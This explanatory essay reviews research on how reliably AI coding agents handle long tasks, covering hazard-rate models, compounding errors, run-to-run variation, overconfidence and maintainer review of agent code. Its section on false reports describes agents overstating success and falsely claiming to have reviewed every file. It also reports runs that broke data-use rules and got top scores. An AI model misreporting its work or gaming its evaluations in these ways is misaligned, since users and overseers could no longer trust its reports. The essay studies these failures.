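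The best agents in November 2026 reportedly had a 50% horizon of about one 40-hour week. A month-long task is four times as long, so the last column shows their chance of completing one, which is 6%, 23% or 16% depending on the curve.

The curves differ less in the dates they imply. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard rate, 28 months after it on the logistic curve and 31 months after it on the Weibull curve. Ord estimated a delay of about four years at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

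### Whether the hazard really falls during a task

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a k below 1 even if the hazard rate is constant within each task, so a k below 1 doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes 72% of the one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, that would imply a 4% success rate on ten-hour tasks, but the agent completes 25% of them because it still succeeds at half of the easy ones. A single curve fitted to all the tasks will therefore show a falling hazard rate.

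Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that any logistic curve with a β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates. Zhao also proved that a Weibull curve with a k below 1 could arise even if the hazard rate rises within every task. Hamilton's k is therefore only a lower limit on the k within a task.

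Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task with the same hazard rate, since both require two hours without failure. Zhao used METR's data to estimate the task length at which one run succeeds as rarely as two runs of the original task both succeed. For the leading models, that length was typically about 1.4 times the original, not twice. Runs of the same task have the same outcome so often that differences between tasks explain much of the gentle decline in success with length, and the decline that remains within each task is steep. Taken at face value, this means the hazard rate rises during a task.

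The result depends on which tasks are included, though. Zhao could rule out a constant hazard rate for nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data, but for none of them using only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The result also holds only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Nobody yet knows whether an agent's hazard rate rises or falls as it works.

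### How mistakes build up

Experiments can make a task longer without making its steps harder, which isn't possible with METR's collection of different tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, only the ability to keep repeating these steps.

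If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability p^n. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 690. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at the same success rate. The length of task a model can complete can therefore grow exponentially while its scores on short tests rise only slightly, from 99% towards 100%, and progress seems to have stalled.

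The models did worse than this calculation suggests. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group that Sinha and colleagues tested, was below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, so the models were not making independent errors at a fixed rate.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100, but the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was itself a problem. When the history contained wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell for both small and large models, and it fell further as the number of errors increased. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue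 a text in the most likely way, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more steps at once. When asked to add up a list in a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Since the leading agents now use reasoning models, self-conditioning in this narrow form is probably not what limits them. However, adding numbers is very different from software development, where an agent chooses its own steps and can go back to fix them.

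Mistakes also cluster in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs of agents fixing software, working in a terminal and analysing biological data. Annotators marked the first step in each run that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. In the software and terminal runs, which had labels for every step, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. Some of this must come from difficult stretches in which several steps would have gone wrong anyway, so the ratio doesn't measure self-conditioning. But it does mean that a fixed, independent error rate per step describes real runs poorly.

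### Lost details and failed recoveries

An agent can also fail on a long task because it stops acting on something it read earlier. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested how well agents survive and build in a simulated world, a setting far from programming. Most agents eventually recovered when the simulation rejected an action, for example by finding a valid building site after several failed attempts. They did worse at remembering details from the documentation, or at completing the last steps of a long procedure, when no error message prompted them.

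*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested an obvious remedy, giving agents somewhere to write notes, and found that a simple version didn't work. Ten models could save notes, which the scaffold then inserted into every later request. On tasks of more than half an hour, this made six models worse and helped none. Writing notes used up some of the allowed steps, and the notes took up space in each later request. The test covered only this simple notebook, so it provides little evidence about the compaction and memory tools in products such as Codex.

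Recovery matters more than the number of mistakes if most mistakes are repairable. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, agents solved the task after a first mistake only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases they never noticed the mistake. Nearly three quarters of the runs were terminal tasks, so these averages mostly describe those. Agents on software tasks often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed what they had missed. Agents on terminal tasks were more likely to notice a mistake and remain stuck. Rahman and colleagues found that recovery depended on the task and its feedback, not on the scaffold.

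The mistakes that made a run fail were mostly errors of reasoning and planning, and invalid commands tended to result from them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports something similar for agents that operate ordinary computer applications. Of 619 failed runs, only 19% failed because the agent carried out an action incorrectly. The rest failed because the agent misread the screen, planned badly or ended the run at the wrong point, and these errors produce no warning.

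The same paper suggests that recovery is partly a separate skill. Further training on successful runs raised one model's success rate from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its rate of recovery from failed states stayed at 0.35%. Another model, trained specifically in recovery, rescued 14.9% of Kimi K3's failed runs, more than Kimi K3 did. Yet that model completed only 24.5% of the tasks when starting from scratch, compared with 66.9% for Kimi K3. An agent that learned to recover as well as it now works from a clean start could complete much longer tasks, even if it made just as many mistakes.

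### Whether long tasks are simply harder

All these mechanisms make length itself a cause of failure. But Hamilton warns that human time and difficulty are "basically the same thing" in METR's data. An agent may fail a ten-hour task because the task requires an insight that the agent would miss in any context, rather than because small errors pile up over ten hours.

Khanal and colleagues offer the most direct look at this across different kinds of work. They divided 396 tasks equally between software, web research and document processing, and between four ranges of estimated human time. The ten models were all open-weight, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5. The study included none of the leading closed models and turned off extended reasoning in the two Qwen models. Each model attempted each task three times with and three times without the notebook, for a total of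 23,392 completed runs. Without the notebook, average success rates were as follows:

| Estimated human time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 still completed at least 80% of the longest tasks, after rounding, while the two weakest models completed 8%. The scaffold stopped any run that reached a limit on steps or input text, which may have cut short some long attempts that would have succeeded.

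Figures from Khanal and colleagues suggest that success falls more slowly with human task time than independent errors would predict, although they conclude that it falls faster. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the shortest tasks and 22% of those that take 30 minutes to two hours. Khanal and colleagues predicted 33% for the longer tasks by treating them as about four times as long as the shortest. But the longer tasks are at least six times as long as a five-minute task. A ratio of six lowers the prediction to 19%, and the typical ratio is probably nearer 20, which lowers it to 0.4%.

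How much scores fell depended heavily on the kind of work. With partial credit for completed subtasks, the average software score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes might require only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take a person just as long. A person spends much of that time reading, which a language model does almost instantly.

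The share of runs that ended before the agent had completed even the first subtask also rose with task length, from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Khanal and colleagues see this as a sign that errors persist from step to step. But an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so a more natural reading is that long tasks are often harder, or at least larger, from the beginning.

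A minute of human time evidently doesn't carry a fixed risk of failure. Nguyen and Fithian also found that success rates in METR's data stay roughly flat between two and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only about 21% of 30-minute tasks. The mismatch is larger across fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks and found that models had horizons of only seconds to minutes in some domains, when the best models had horizons of an hour or more on METR's software tasks.

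The objection is largely right about collections of different tasks, but length still has an effect of its own. Sinha and colleagues showed this with steps that never became harder. Zhao compared the same steps inside a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, worked through 100 chains of simple sums, eight times each, in which each sum used the previous result. The short version of each chain was the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued.

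The main cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt, though it added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The effect was larger in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect can't carry over to coding agents. But the experiment contradicts an assumption behind both Ord's model and Zhao's reading of METR's data, that the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task.

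When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to about the level of the short version. A developer could try the same with a month of work by splitting it into short tasks and starting each from a correct result. That would help with accumulated errors and overlong context if someone or something could check whether each intermediate result was correct. It wouldn't help with a step that the agent can't complete even from a correct starting point.

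## How much do results differ when an agent repeats the same task?

In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and succeeded in only some runs on the rest.

Rerunning the agent can help only on tasks where its results are mixed. For tasks it always fails, the user needs a better agent, a smaller task or a person. But after a single failure, the user can't tell which kind of task it is. Suppose the agent always fails on as many tasks as it has mixed results on, and succeeds half the time on each mixed task. Two thirds of its first failures will then be on tasks it always fails, so a second attempt after a failure will succeed only one time in six.

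"Always" here means in every one of a handful of runs. With six runs per task, an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would pass all six about 53% of the time. With more runs, some tasks would move from the consistent groups into the mixed one.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* shows a similar split in ten runs of each agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Its figures imply that in five attempts at each task, an agent built on the open-weight model Devstral-2 succeeded every time on 49% of tasks, sometimes on 27%, and never on 24%. The agent's average success rate was 63.5%, so if every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded all five times on only about 10%. A weaker model, DeepSWE-preview, succeeded every time on 15.5%, sometimes on 37%, and never on 47%.

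### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory runs with the same input produce the same text.

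An agent's results can differ between runs even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks the most probable token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, benchmark scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

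In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning matched for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent worse. It cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31% to 20% in one scaffold, while Devstral-2's hardly changed.

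Some of the variation comes from vague requests. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 short office tasks, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same query, so any differences between runs came from the models. When two runs diverged, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time. The average overlap between runs in the details of their tool calls fell from 0.72 to 0.52 when the request was vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". That effect was larger than the differences between models, which suggests that a clearer instruction may improve consistency more than a different model would. But the models were old by late 2026 (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the newest), and only four of the tasks were vague.

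Yagubyan's agents mostly called the same tools in the same order each time. They varied details such as the wording of a search, with no clear effect on success. The choice and order of tools mattered more. When these were stable across runs, 90% of the runs were correct, compared with 61% when they were not.

Outside a simulation, the tools and the model can change too. Web pages change and servers time out. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026) point out that a team using a hosted model can't even keep the model constant, because the provider may change the build, load or routing without changing the model's name.

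### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the broadest attempt to measure these differences. Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months, and the final version covers 15 released over 24 months. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure it with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
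|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and consume similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and interfaces, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both |
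| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations do |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, since an average would hide rare disasters.

The researchers tested agents on GAIA and τ-bench, neither of which consists of software tasks that take people hours. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, because others had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked agents to rate their own confidence after finishing.

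Accuracy rose steadily with newer models, but the reliability score rose only a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the instruction was reworded. Across runs, agents chose similar types of action but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a task in more ways.

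The preprint's formula for outcome consistency had a mistake. For each task, it took the variance of the results across runs, divided it by p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But the usual formula for the variance of a small sample multiplies p(1 − p) by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results. The score came out at −0.25, which the researchers' formula raised to zero. The final version uses (2p − 1)² instead:

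| Successes in five runs | Preprint score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The preprint's average was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five on a task scored no better than one that succeeded twice. Four readers independently noticed the problem, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page where the group publishes its current scores.

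The new formula still scores inconsistent agents slightly too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it will score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and sometimes split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance.

The tracker adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but doesn't include Opus 4.8 or any later models. Its 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Princeton reports that the new models are noticeably more accurate, but that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The group also blocked several ways agents had been able to find GAIA's answers, including through a file that contained them and online copies of the benchmark.

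There is good reason to be cautious about the headline claim that reliability lags behind accuracy, because the reliability score has less room to rise. Robustness makes up a third of that score and lies between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent in the tracker, so it could barely rise even if agents became perfect. A composite score like this will nearly always rise more slowly than an accuracy score that started below 20%.

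The corrected figures for outcome consistency are also more encouraging than the headline. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, and the other eleven between 0.55 and 0.80. Part of that advantage comes from the formula, because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to be inconsistent. The same is true of an agent that nearly always fails, and the least accurate agent, at 17% accuracy, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. A high score therefore doesn't show whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails, which is what matters most to a user.

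Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect. They are right, and the tracker includes two agents with about 50% accuracy whose outcome consistency is 0.55 and 0.67. They acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be in normal use. Their strongest evidence is that agents remain sensitive to wording and poor at recognizing their own failures as accuracy rises. They have weaker evidence that outcomes are no more repeatable than they used to be.

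### How much coding agents vary

On a large benchmark, most of the random variation between runs averages out. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, each agent's best and worst scores over ten complete runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. That is enough to make a published improvement of two or three points doubtful, but small compared with the differences on individual tasks. *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve code without changing what it does, also found fairly steady totals over five runs, including one agent, built on GPT-4.1, that scored 0.0 every time.

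A developer with a single task doesn't benefit from such averaging. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested this case by repeatedly giving agents the same machine-learning job, which was to improve a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw. The original program scored 0.715. In the main experiment, six combinations of scaffold and model each did the job 52 times.

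| | Score |
|---|---|
| Lowest average among the six combinations | 0.7361 |
| Highest average among the six combinations | 0.7456 |
| Difference between them | 0.0095 |
| Typical standard deviation between runs of one combination | 0.0107 |

So luck mattered about as much as the choice of agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairs of combinations that used the same model, averaging three runs of each combination. The worse one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. They estimate that it would take roughly 40 to more than 100 runs of each to tell two such combinations apart.

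Every run that followed the rules improved the program, but by inconsistent amounts, the smallest only 0.0007. Ten of the 312 runs broke the restrictions on how to use the data, although all the runs had the same instructions. Those ten included the seven highest scores.

Results vary more on tasks that involve several applications. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an agent built on a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on its third. One built on Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this variation to the number of decisions involved, since runs can diverge at each one. Three attempts at one task are only an illustration, but the explanation fits the other experiments, in which runs diverged early.

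An agent can produce quite different software each time it repeats a task, even when the scores are similar. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compared seven programs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from the same request. Their functional scores were all between 38 and 42, but the programs had between 10 and 17 source files and between 41 and 626 lines of code for visual styling. The work of maintaining such a program would therefore differ considerably from run to run.

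Some evidence suggests that newer models and more reasoning reduce the variation. In the same experiments, six programs written by Opus 4.7 at high reasoning effort scored between 39 and 42, and all six written at the next level up scored 42. *EvoWeb* (2026), in which agents carry out ten successive requests on a web application, ran its full evaluation three times. The standard deviation between runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. *EvoWeb* acknowledges that three runs give only a rough estimate, and results on individual requests can vary even when the total is steady.

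Cost and running time also vary. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for resources such as money, time and calls to the model, then average the results and convert them into a score. Converting the tracker's scores back suggests that resource use typically varied by about 20 to 40% around its average when an agent repeated a task, though this was on GAIA and τ-bench, which are not coding benchmarks. For coding, *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) ran each of 27 tasks ten times on a tidy version of the code and ten times on a messy one. The number of tokens used differed greatly between runs of the same task on the same code, and the number of files the agent read varied even more.

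The choice of scaffold can affect cost far more than chance variation between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that, with the same model, their job cost $0.08 per run in the scaffold pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of the difference came from how much of the repeated text the provider could serve from a cache at a lower price.

### Do agents know when they have failed?

Variation would matter much less if an agent could identify which of its results were wrong. To do that, it must be more confident about its successes than its failures, which researchers call discrimination. Calibration, meaning that confidence matches the success rate, isn't enough. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time and gives every result a 35% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the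 chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested both on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of changes to real software. After an agent finished a task, a second agent built on the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

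| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely distinguished good work from bad. Estimates the models made before starting work were slightly better at this, though the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% three quarters of the way through, and it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded.

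Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell equally for right and wrong solutions, so it became less overconfident without getting better at spotting failures. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates calibrated them much better than the search for bugs did. This suggests that overconfidence is fairly easy to correct from outside, but that it is harder to fix a reviewer's inability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The reviewers could read the code but not run it, so these results probably understate how well an agent with access to tests can judge a solution. The models were also about a year old by late 2026.

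The Princeton scores show the same imbalance. Calibration has improved considerably in recent models, but discrimination has mostly worsened on GAIA. In the tracker, AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest value.

An agent could score well on discrimination just by recognising hard tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separated this from the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step its chance of eventually succeeding. In a simulated household, the model learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but telling successful from failed attempts at the same task was harder. If coding agents are similar, they will be better at warning users about tasks they can never do than about failed attempts at tasks they sometimes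 complete.

Even the first ability may be less impressive than it looks, because a long run may be as good a sign of failure as anything the agent says. In two of three environments, a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output predicted the outcome of recorded runs better than the trained model's confidence did.

### False reports of success

In everyday use, agents finish with a report of what they did, and the user decides whether to believe it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports from real conversations between developers and agents against the records of the agents' work, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. A report can contain such a claim even when the task succeeded, so this is not the share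 of tasks that failed.

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted were a problem after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's running time.

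The best current evidence on recent models comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to describe how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context window, and the researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 68% of the 1,140 runs. In 80% of these runs, the agent either claimed full coverage in its final report or didn't mention the gap.

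| Model | Reviews covering every file | Incomplete reviews claiming full coverage | Incomplete reviews not mentioning the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |

Across all twelve models, agents completed 366 reviews and falsely claimed to have completed another 409. Even if they described all 366 complete reviews as complete, such claims would be true only 47% of the time. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed to have looked at every file missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had. Agents can easily take shortcuts when reading many files, so these rates may not carry over to writing code, where a failing test can make an agent notice its mistake.

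Agents' admissions of failure seem to be much more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build and improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. In several of these, the agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted that the work was partial or had failed. On this small sample, users can believe an agent that reports failure, but they have to check its work when it reports success.

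## Does passing the tests mean the work is usable?

The automated tests in most coding benchmarks check only how a program behaves on inputs that somebody thought to test. A project's maintainers need more from a change, because they will have to read it, explain it to users and build on it later. They call code mergeable if they would accept it without further changes. In the most careful comparison so far, maintainers would have rejected about half of the aga​ents' submissions that passed the tests, though the newest model included dates from September 2025.

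### What tests leave out

In 2025 METR asked an agent to write a function that extracts part of a text without cutting an emoji in half. The agent's function passed all 26 of the maintainers' tests. But the agent didn't use an existing function that did part of the job, and it added unnecessary checks on the types of the inputs. The submission also lacked adequate tests and documentation and didn't follow the project's formatting rules. METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

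Some requirements appear in neither the instructions nor the tests. Another of METR's tasks was to write a function that applies a given operation to every item in a list. The instructions did not say what the function should return. The maintainers' version returns nothing, while the agent's returns the list, and no test covers the difference. METR's reviewer could not tell from the instructions which was right and did not count the agent's version as an error, but a maintainer would have known or at least had a preference.

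An agent can also change more code than it needs to. Across 6,724 patches (sets of code changes) that passed SWE-bench Verified, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counts 2,717 edited pieces of code that the fixes did not need. The agents' own tests were a poor guide to which edits to remove. When a simulation deleted the edits those tests did not depend on, 23% of the unneeded pieces stayed because a test relied on them, and about one patch in eight stopped working.

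### None of 15 submissions was mergeable

The emoji function was one of 18 tasks that METR took from two large open-source projects, a JavaScript library called stdlib and a Python testing tool called Hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, running in a basic scaffold. It never saw the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

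The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then picked one run at random from each of 15 tasks and reviewed the code by hand. Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests, and none was mergeable.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
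| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four submissions is a very small sample, so each accounts for 25 percentage points in the last column. Still, all 15 submissions had at least three of the five problems, and apart from the main function, those that passed the tests had about as many problems as those that failed. The tests also missed an error in the main function of one passing submission.

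METR's instructions probably explain some of this. METR told the agent to run the project's style checks, which evidently didn't help much, but it never mentioned documentation. It asked for evidence that the solution worked and for any scripts the agent had used to test it, but not for tests in the form the project uses. A developer who knew these projects would have asked for documentation and for tests in that form. METR also points out that both projects have unusually high standards and that agents may do better on projects with lower ones.

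The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission mergeable, a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole task. The average for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human solution, and the maintainers were not involved.

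### Maintainers rejected about half

METR (2026) ran a larger study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 agent submissions, covering 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The submissions came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and all but a few had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, gave their main reason if not, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR did not tell them which submissions came from an AI.

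People disagree about code, so METR measured how often these maintainers would reject good work by slipping in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the agents' scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the submissions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the scores based on maintainers' decisions were only a third to a half of the test scores.

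The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found that more of its passing submissions did not properly solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many submissions that would once have failed the tests passed them and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse.

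METR also calculated time horizons from both kinds of verdict, using SWE-bench's own estimates of how long each problem takes a person.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Horizons shrink much more than success rates because success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. If a stricter judge lowers the whole curve, the point where it crosses 50% moves to much shorter tasks. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because SWE-bench has few very short or very long problems, so METR had to extrapolate, and because the horizons appear to use the maintainers' raw decisions, and the maintainers judged human code harshly too. This table therefore doesn't justify dividing the working-week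 horizon of late 2026 by six. METR's own conclusion that tests overstate the horizon by a large amount does seem safe.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. It shrank to four points a year when METR counted only models that were the best available when they were released.

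### How much of the gap is the reviewers' doing

The maintainers rejected a third of the human-written code that projects had already accepted, so their standard is arguably too strict to be the test of whether work is usable. On average they rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that they considered most of that code nearly finished and that many of the rejections concerned details on which another maintainer might have decided differently.

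METR's adjustment corrects for this if reviewers reject acceptable work equally often regardless of who wrote it. But the 68% is based on 47 patches, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81% from sampling error alone, and METR's intervals don't account for this uncertainty. If the true figure were 55%, the adjusted share of passing submissions that maintainers reject would drop from about half to somewhat over a third.

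A second METR analysis used maintainers' ratings of how close each submission was to being mergeable, instead of their final yes-or-no decisions. It counted a submission as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there, a level that about 85% of the human patches reached. By this measure, the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. Picky reviewers therefore explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

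Automated tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can be too strict for a benchmark because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. The effect seems small on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems have some flaw. When METR's maintainers reviewed submissions that had failed the tests, they found good ones for only one of 27 problems, and correcting for that rate hardly changed METR's results.

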